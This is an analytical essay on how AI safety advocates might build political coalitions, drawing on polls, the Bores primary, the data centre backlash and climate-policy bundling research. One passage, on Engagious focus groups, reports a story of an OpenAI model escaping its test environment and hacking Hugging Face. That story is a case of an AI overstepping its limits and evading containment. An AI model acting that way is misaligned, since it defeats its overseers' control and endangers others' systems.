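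One survey gives slight support to the idea that some partner issues are riskier than others. Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychology studies, asked Americans about 16 possible concerns in October 2025. Political views had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, but conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination.

A message about catastrophic risk that leaves out coalition partners' causes can also appeal to only one side. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an earlier round of tests in which people were told to worry about catastrophic risk because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

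So far neither party has a clear lead with voters on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,001 registered voters in April, 51% said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error.

### Why extinction ranks last

Existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in a Seismic Foundation poll of more than 10,000 people in five countries. Job losses and the effect on human relationships both ranked higher, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports. The foundation is a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety.

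*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach and colleagues, who also work at Seismic, describes three psychological barriers to acting on warnings of extinction. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, and they have nothing in their own lives to connect with extinction. By contrast, most people can picture losing a job or watching a child confide in a chatbot.

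A British trial by the research group Social Change Lab supports the same conclusion. In March 2026 the group reported how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and human extinction 14.

People who want a broad movement take the low ranking as proof that AI safety advocates need partners, but it fits equally well with Leicht's warning about frontier duties being dropped. Both can be right, because an issue with too little support to win alone is also easy to trade away in negotiations.

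People can also rank a risk low and still worry about it a great deal. Someone who is very worried about extinction and slightly more worried about work will rank extinction second. A risk's rank also depends on what else is on the list. The list in the Clearer Thinking study included the suffering of AI systems, which came last.

People who believe in the danger rarely treat it as a priority, which is the harder problem for AI safety advocates. In a 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A lawmaker who ignores the subject therefore risks few votes, even among people who expect extinction.

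Advocates may not need to convince people of the risk of extinction to win their support for AI rules. Engagious found that people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. This support is wide but probably shallow, so a bill's sponsor can cite it, but it won't scare a committee chair into holding a vote they have decided against.

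### From Bannon to Sanders

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is the most ambitious attempt to combine separate worries about AI into one cross-party demand. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which the veteran consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing".

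They endorsed the same document, but much of it, including the principles on chatbot testing and content labels, isn't about catastrophe. Its headings include "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". The conditional ban on superintelligence does address catastrophic risk, and rules that hold companies responsible could too, depending on which harms they cover. According to the newspaper, the new allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears.

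By Leicht's reasoning, the declaration is therefore a weak guide to which bill its signers would support. Sanders and Beck could both want humans in charge and still disagree about a licensing agency. But the declaration kept its ban on superintelligence, which should have been among the first clauses cut if broad alliances always dropped catastrophic risk from their texts.

Some AI safety work has already moved towards more familiar subjects. A fellowship in Berkeley that trains social media creators required 60% of their content during the eight-week programme to be about AI's effects on society. Both workplace automation and catastrophe counted, so a fellow could meet the requirement without mentioning extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about work and jobs. Organisers could call this recruitment, because she reaches women and members of the African diaspora who might otherwise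 hear nothing from the AI safety movement. It could still become a drift away from catastrophic risk, depending on what her audience hears next.

ControlAI kept its message narrow and reached people through creators who already had audiences. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. ControlAI didn't have to adopt a second cause to reach that many people, though views don't necessarily lead to votes.

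Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in the technology industry call AI safety advocates "doomers" who want rules that would favour Anthropic. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, says the money on both sides has polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. She thinks this has also hurt work on civil rights. In her account, a fight between AI companies and AI safety advocates is harming an AI ethics group, whereas the usual complaint is that AI ethics work harms AI safety.

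### The backlash against data centres

Opposition to data centres is a good test of drift because it is popular, local and only loosely related to catastrophic risk. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise (The Star, *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them*, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens at about the same time and let them answer "neutral". In that survey, 49% were opposed and 21% were in support.

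Support for data centres seems to depend heavily on their effect on energy bills. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of respondents would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 to their monthly energy bill.

Andy Masley, an effective altruist who writes about AI's environmental impact, thinks the backlash is neutral to somewhat harmful for AI safety. He stresses that he is unsure. His case runs roughly as follows:

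- *Motives.* When a survey let opponents of data centres explain themselves in their own words, very few mentioned anything like the concerns of AI safety advocates.
- *Effect.* A company refused by one county usually builds in another. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked centres elsewhere.
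- *Target.* Companies train frontier models at perhaps a dozen sites, often far from angry neighbours. Local bans mostly hit the centres that run finished models, so AI gets slower and dearer for the public while the riskiest development continues.
- *Credit.* A politician who backs a moratorium looks tough on AI. Whoever then proposes rules for frontier models is asking for a second AI bill, which voters may think unnecessary.

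The last point is the most worrying form of the drift argument, because it doesn't require any AI safety group to change its priorities. Masley knows of no such group that spreads the misleading statistics about water, but politicians could still satisfy the public's wish for action with a largely symbolic measure.

So far, though, his evidence for this is political commentary, and he cites no frontier bill that failed because a moratorium took its place. Illinois passed its frontier law in May 2026, when protests against data centres were already common across the country, so legislators can evidently deal with both.

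Masley also objects to false claims on principle. AI safety advocates ask people to believe very strange things about the future, and he thinks they will lose the right to be heard if they exaggerate simple facts about water. He worries that people who see AI as a wasteful gimmick will find it harder to believe that it could be dangerous. He would still talk to the protesters, and sees the backlash as a chance to interest many more people in AI. He says a national moratorium combined with strict export controls to stop China from catching up is one outcome that might prove him wrong.

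His argument is a stronger reason to avoid repeating the protesters' weakest claims than to avoid working with the protesters. A shared campaign for public reporting on large training sites, for example, would not need statistics about water. The complaints also differ in partisan appeal. AP-NORC found that Democrats care more than Republicans about AI's environmental harm, whereas electricity bills affect people in both parties.

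### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Public First, a network of political committees connected to Americans for Responsible Innovation, spent heavily to elect him, while the industry-backed network Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him. Micah Lasher won the primary. Leicht describes him as the presumptive nominee from the start.

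Leicht puts the spending on behalf of Bores at $19 million and thinks it achieved little beyond raising Bores's profile and drawing attention to technology money in elections. The side effects trouble him more. Each network has a reason to enter any race the other has entered, since a win for one is a public defeat for the other, and a race that attracts both soon becomes about AI. According to Leicht, congressional leaders now encourage members to take no position on AI, some candidates refuse to discuss it, and early donors feel they have paid for little besides expensive advertisements.

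If he is right, political capital isn't a fixed sum that a group divides among causes. Part of Public First's spending cancelled out Leading the Future's, and Leicht argues that an opponent can derail a conspicuous effort for a fraction of its cost. Coalition partners also didn't cause this waste. Bores was known for a bill that covered only frontier AI, and no union or children's group had diverted the money.

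Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become rich when their companies go public and to spend some of their money on AI policy. Trusted organisations and willing politicians would then be scarcer than money, so a group that lost its reputation in one contest could be hurt more by that than by the $19 million it spent.

Political operatives defend the spending for Bores by arguing that, without it, Leading the Future would have gained a reputation for ending the careers of people its donors dislike. They have a point, because that reputation could have deterred legislators elsewhere who were deciding whether to sponsor bills like his. But Bores lost anyway, so it is hard to say whether the money kept the group from gaining that reputation.

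Leicht also reports an argument for committing all resources to one broad alliance. On this view, Democrats will lead on regulating technology, but no Democrat can win against unions, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion together, so AI safety donors should join the coalition that can win. Leicht replies that extra money has little effect in races that are already fiercely contested, and again prefers many separate groups.

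One primary can't settle that disagreement. Lasher was the favourite, so Bores might have lost by more without the spending, or by less if the spending had never provoked a response. The votes of Democrats in Manhattan don't show how Republicans see AI safety, and those voters may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI. The silence in Congress may also have another cause. Leicht himself told ChinaTalk that politicians in both parties were hiding because they didn't yet know which way opinion was moving or what policies to ask for, and that they would wait for the polling after the midterms.

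## Research on divided attention, bundled policies and lobbying coalitions

Polls rarely show whether a message or an added clause changed anyone's mind, but experiments can, because researchers choose at random who sees it. Little of this research is about AI coalitions, so some of the most useful evidence comes from climate policy. AI safety advocates also draw this comparison when they warn about partisanship.

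### Whether one worry about AI crowds out another

AI ethics advocates complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Depending on the study, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

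The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant difference, but the larger third study found no such drop. People in the third study also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

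AI safety advocates who distrust broad coalitions fear the opposite, that present harms will crowd out catastrophic risk. The group that read about immediate harms could help test this, but Hoes and Gilardi's published analysis focuses on the effects of the existential headlines.

Participants using a rating scale can also give both kinds of risk the highest score, whereas a lobbyist who spends an afternoon on a chatbot bill can't spend the same afternoon on audits. The fear about diverted effort is mostly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

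A field experiment on American state legislators came closer to testing the people this fear concerns. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and some only described the organisation. According to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, messages about ethical harm engaged legislators as much as messages about economic competitiveness, and party made no difference. Mentioning ethics evidently did not make Republican offices ignore AI policy. But the researchers sent the emails before 2022, while the subject was much less contentious, and legislators give up far less by reading an email than by casting a vote.

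### From concern to action

People who want a broad AI movement hope that familiar issues such as jobs will attract voters who then pressure politicians. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether political messages about jobs have that effect. In autumn 2024 they recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictional politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy. Participants could later choose a petition to sign on Change.org.

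Of those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which included a promise to protect workers, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. But it did not make people significantly more willing to sign a petition, and the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness by about 3 points. Overall, 43% of participants said they would sign something and about 3% did. When the researchers questioned 2,991 people again around two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

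These results suggest that an AI safety group would gain less than it might hope from simply talking about jobs. They also make it seem less likely that a few speeches about jobs would create a movement strong enough to capture the group. But a union that organises its members for months might have much more influence than one statement by a fictional politician.

The study gives some support to Leicht's concern that lawmakers can easily satisfy vague demands. All three statements slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. People wanted politicians to act, but the message's direction had little effect on which of these policies they preferred.

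Engagious tested a broad message more directly in focus groups in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women heard a script that began with jobs, data centres, children and privacy, moved on to catastrophic risk, and ended with proposals for regulation. After technology executives' warnings did not convince conservatives, the researchers rewrote the script to describe how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk now seemed plausible to both sides. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, though they preferred specific measures to "more regulation".

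Engagious concludes that one story can appeal to people of both ideologies, but it does not report how many people took part. Both versions seem to have started with present harms, so the comparison mainly tests the example about Hugging Face, and a script that went straight to that incident might have worked just as well. The message was broad, but its list of present harms left out discrimination, the subject that AI safety advocates most often expect conservatives to dislike.

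### What divides state legislators

No participants in these experiments were told which party supported a policy. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) looked for the points where party divisions appeared in real legislatures. They surveyed 129 state legislators in the winter of 2021–22, about 2% of those they invited, and studied debates over AI rules that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022.

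In the survey, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. They disagreed more about remedies, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight.

In the debates, agreement between the parties tended to weaken when lawmakers turned to racial discrimination. A 2019 Illinois law, which both parties supported, required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some of those employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. In Colorado, a 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. The next year, some Republicans who had opposed it supported limits on facial recognition by police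 and schools, in a debate where discrimination was only one of several concerns.

This is better evidence for partisan coding than one senator's speech or one hostile article, because it follows similar groups of lawmakers across different bills. It suggests that adding a clause on racial bias could lose a frontier AI bill some Republican votes.

The Colorado bills differed in other ways. Ten insurance associations testified against the 2021 law or asked for major changes, while civil rights and consumer groups supported it. Only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill, and all six academics who testified supported it. Republicans may have been responding to pressure from organised businesses as much as to the subject of race. The study covers only bills that became law, and none of them dealt with catastrophic risk.

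Jacobson and colleagues also found a case in which a wider subject may have reduced party conflict. Policing usually divides the parties, but the facial recognition bill also covered schools, which helped keep the debate from becoming another argument about criminal justice. The researchers call this "subsystem shopping": advocates choose which established policy area to place a new issue in. AI safety advocates could do the same by putting frontier AI duties in a cybersecurity bill, as British ministers have begun to do.

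### Climate packages in surveys

Climate campaigners have argued about package bills for much longer than AI safety advocates have. In 2020 Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes published a survey experiment in which adding economic and social measures to climate policy increased public support. Stokes and Mildenberger (2020) wrote that their research found this increase "even among Republicans". Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, instead say that support in the 2020 experiment rose among Democrats and did not change among Republicans. In both accounts, the added measures did not reduce Republican support.

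Marshall and colleagues' own experiment was less encouraging. In 2021 they asked 2,521 American adults, half liberal and half conservative, about four climate policies, including a carbon tax that returned the money to taxpayers and a rule that 80% of electricity be carbon-free by 2030. Some participants saw the policies alone, while others saw each one paired with something else. The researchers measured support on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support).

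| Addition to the climate policy | Change in average support | Whose support fell |
|---|---|---|
| Social justice, such as a share of public contracts for firms owned by women or racial minorities | −0.05 | Conservatives and moderates |
| Economic redistribution, such as higher taxes on rich households or public health insurance | 0.00 | Nobody's, to a significant degree |
| Better roads, bridges and railways | −0.01, not significant | Nobody's, to a significant degree |
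| A pause on new federal environmental rules | −0.08 | Liberals and moderates |

None of the additions increased support. Leaf Van Boven, one of the researchers, explains in UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations* that people dislike policies they oppose more strongly than they like policies they favour. If the same is true of AI, many clauses in a bill will probably lose it more public support than they gain.

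The results of the two experiments differ less than they appear to, because Marshall and colleagues also found a pattern similar to the 2020 result for economic measures, though it was too small to be statistically significant. Matt Burgess, another of the researchers, suggests that economic additions are safer because the average American is economically liberal and socially conservative. Applied to AI, this would make a clause about lost jobs less risky than one about discrimination. That is an inference from climate policy, but Clearer Thinking's survey is consistent with it.

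The largest loss came from pausing environmental rules, which was meant to please conservatives but put liberals off without winning conservatives over. Preemption might have a similar effect in an AI bill, since it is also a concession to people who want less regulation and it angered many supporters of AI rules in June 2026. But sponsors usually offer preemption to lawmakers and companies, who can promise something in return, as survey respondents can't.

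### How the Green New Deal became a party badge

Marshall and colleagues deliberately left party names out of their questions, but voters usually learn who supports a prominent bill. The Green New Deal shows how much difference this can make. The proposal combined action on climate change with measures against economic and racial inequality, and its best-known supporter was Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat in Congress.

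*The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) reports surveys of registered voters taken shortly before and after the Green New Deal became famous. In late 2018, 82% of respondents had heard nothing about it. Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?* reports that 81% supported it when the researchers described it in a paragraph about renewable electricity, energy efficiency and job training. DeSmog's *Green New Deal Has Broad Bipartisan Support* (2019) noted that the survey did not associate the idea with either party.

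By April 2019, 58% of voters had heard at least a little about the proposal, up from 17% in December, Axios' *The state of the Green New Deal* (2019) reports. Democrats still overwhelmingly supported it, but many Republicans had changed their minds:

| Support for the Green New Deal | December 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate Republicans | 75% | 64% |
| Conservative Republicans | 57% | 32% |
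| Republicans who watch Fox News more than once a week | 54% | 22% |
| Other Republicans | 71% | 56% |

Gustafson and colleagues attribute much of the change to a "Fox News effect", because viewing the channel predicted opposition even after they allowed for other explanations. Yet support also fell by 15 points among Republicans who rarely or never watched it. Some may have learned that the package contained more than the clean energy and job training in the researchers' paragraph, and others only that it was a Democratic proposal. The surveys can't separate these reasons. McConnell, who studies rural support for climate policy, notes that the name "Green New Deal" may itself have come to signal a party, so that people react to it before they consider the contents.

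A package can therefore be popular in a survey and still become a partisan issue. Survey respondents judge a short description that nobody is attacking, whereas voters later hear from politicians and broadcasters who want the package to fail. Polls that find wide support for AI safety standards have the same limitation. A frontier-only bill could also lose support this way. The Green New Deal surveys include no narrower climate proposal that stayed popular after the same publicity, so they don't show that a narrower bill would keep its support.

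The choice of spokespeople may matter as much as the breadth of the text. Republicans heard about the Green New Deal mainly from its opponents, while prominent conservatives helped lead the 2025 campaign against the moratorium on state AI laws.

### Two climate bills in Congress

The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009 would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and made companies hold permits to emit them. Its sponsors offered many free permits to win over industries and the lawmakers who represented them. The House passed it by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour, but the Senate never voted on it.

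The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 combined tax credits for clean energy with lower drug prices and a minimum tax on large corporations. No Republican voted for it. Democrats used the budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, and the act passed the Senate 51–50 with the vice president's vote. In July 2025 President Trump signed a tax and spending bill that repealed part of the act. The Senate had just removed the AI moratorium from the same bill. The new law ended tax credits for buying electric cars and phased out those for wind and solar power much sooner, but it kept credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries for longer.

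Unlike Waxman–Markey, the second bill became law, and its health and tax measures gave Democrats more reasons to vote for it. But it also demanded much less of companies, because it mostly paid them to build clean energy instead of limiting their emissions. Since the second bill was both broader and less demanding, the comparison can't show which difference helped it pass. Its partial repeal illustrates the risk of relying on one party, although its supporters got nearly three years of investment first.

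AI safety advocates could not easily copy this route, because the budget procedure leaves little room for requirements to publish safety frameworks or hire auditors. A frontier AI bill will normally need 60 Senate votes, so being identified with one party could hurt it before it passes, whereas the Inflation Reduction Act was hurt mainly after it passed.

### When mixed lobbying coalitions succeed

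Much lobbying gets little public attention, and in those cases a coalition has to persuade officials more than voters. In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 lobbying coalitions working on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain. Coalitions that mixed different interests, such as business associations and campaign groups, got what they wanted more often than uniform coalitions on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less often on issues that attracted few.

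Junk's explanation is that when many groups are active on an issue, policymakers worry more about deciding without broad support, and coalition members have more reason to settle their differences. On a quiet issue, members still have to spend time reaching agreement and risk their reputations with their own supporters, but the breadth of their support impresses policymakers less.

The moratorium fight drew a lot of public attention, and the coalition's variety helped there, as Junk's results would suggest. The drafting of rules for auditors in Illinois drew much less, and a small group of specialists may be better placed for that kind of work. An AI safety organisation could therefore join a broad coalition for one fight and work alone on the next. However, Junk's European results are correlations, and groups may be more willing to form mixed coalitions on high-profile issues when they already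 expect to win.

In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) examined comments that organisations co-signed on nearly 350 rules that US federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different kinds of organisations, but bipartisan coalitions had no such advantage. Agencies don't need votes to finish a rule, so this finding is weak evidence about how to pass a bill. It would be more relevant if Congress gave a regulator the power to write rules for frontier models.

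The political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz found in 2020 that congressional committees were more likely to consider bills when the groups lobbying for them represented diverse interests. That would be a considerable benefit for a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which stalled in committee.

A mixed coalition might also give its partners a larger shared stock of political capital. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a coalition that includes both parties' allies if they see its bipartisanship as a sign that it will succeed.

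A coalition can get a committee's attention, and even win, without protecting every member's priorities. Researchers usually judge whether a coalition won by comparing the outcome with its shared position, so a law on chatbots could count as a success even for members who had wanted audits of frontier models.

Something like this happened in the remaining case that Jacobson and colleagues studied, a 2019 Idaho bill on software that helps courts decide which defendants to release before trial. Some of the bill's supporters worried that the software was racially biased. Another supporter was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail. Those companies lose business when courts release people without bail. The bill originally required proof that the software was free from bias, as well as public access to information about how it worked.

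Opponents denied that there was a racial problem and doubted that anyone could meet the requirement to prove the absence of bias. Jeff Clayton, the bail group's director, who had helped draft the bill, told a committee that transparency was its most important part, whether or not lawmakers could find a solution to racial bias. The sponsor then removed the requirement, and the legislature passed the rest unanimously.

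Leicht fears that coalition partners will give up frontier duties in this way to save their own clauses. But the clause lost in Idaho was the stricter of the two and the one AI ethics advocates would have cared about most.
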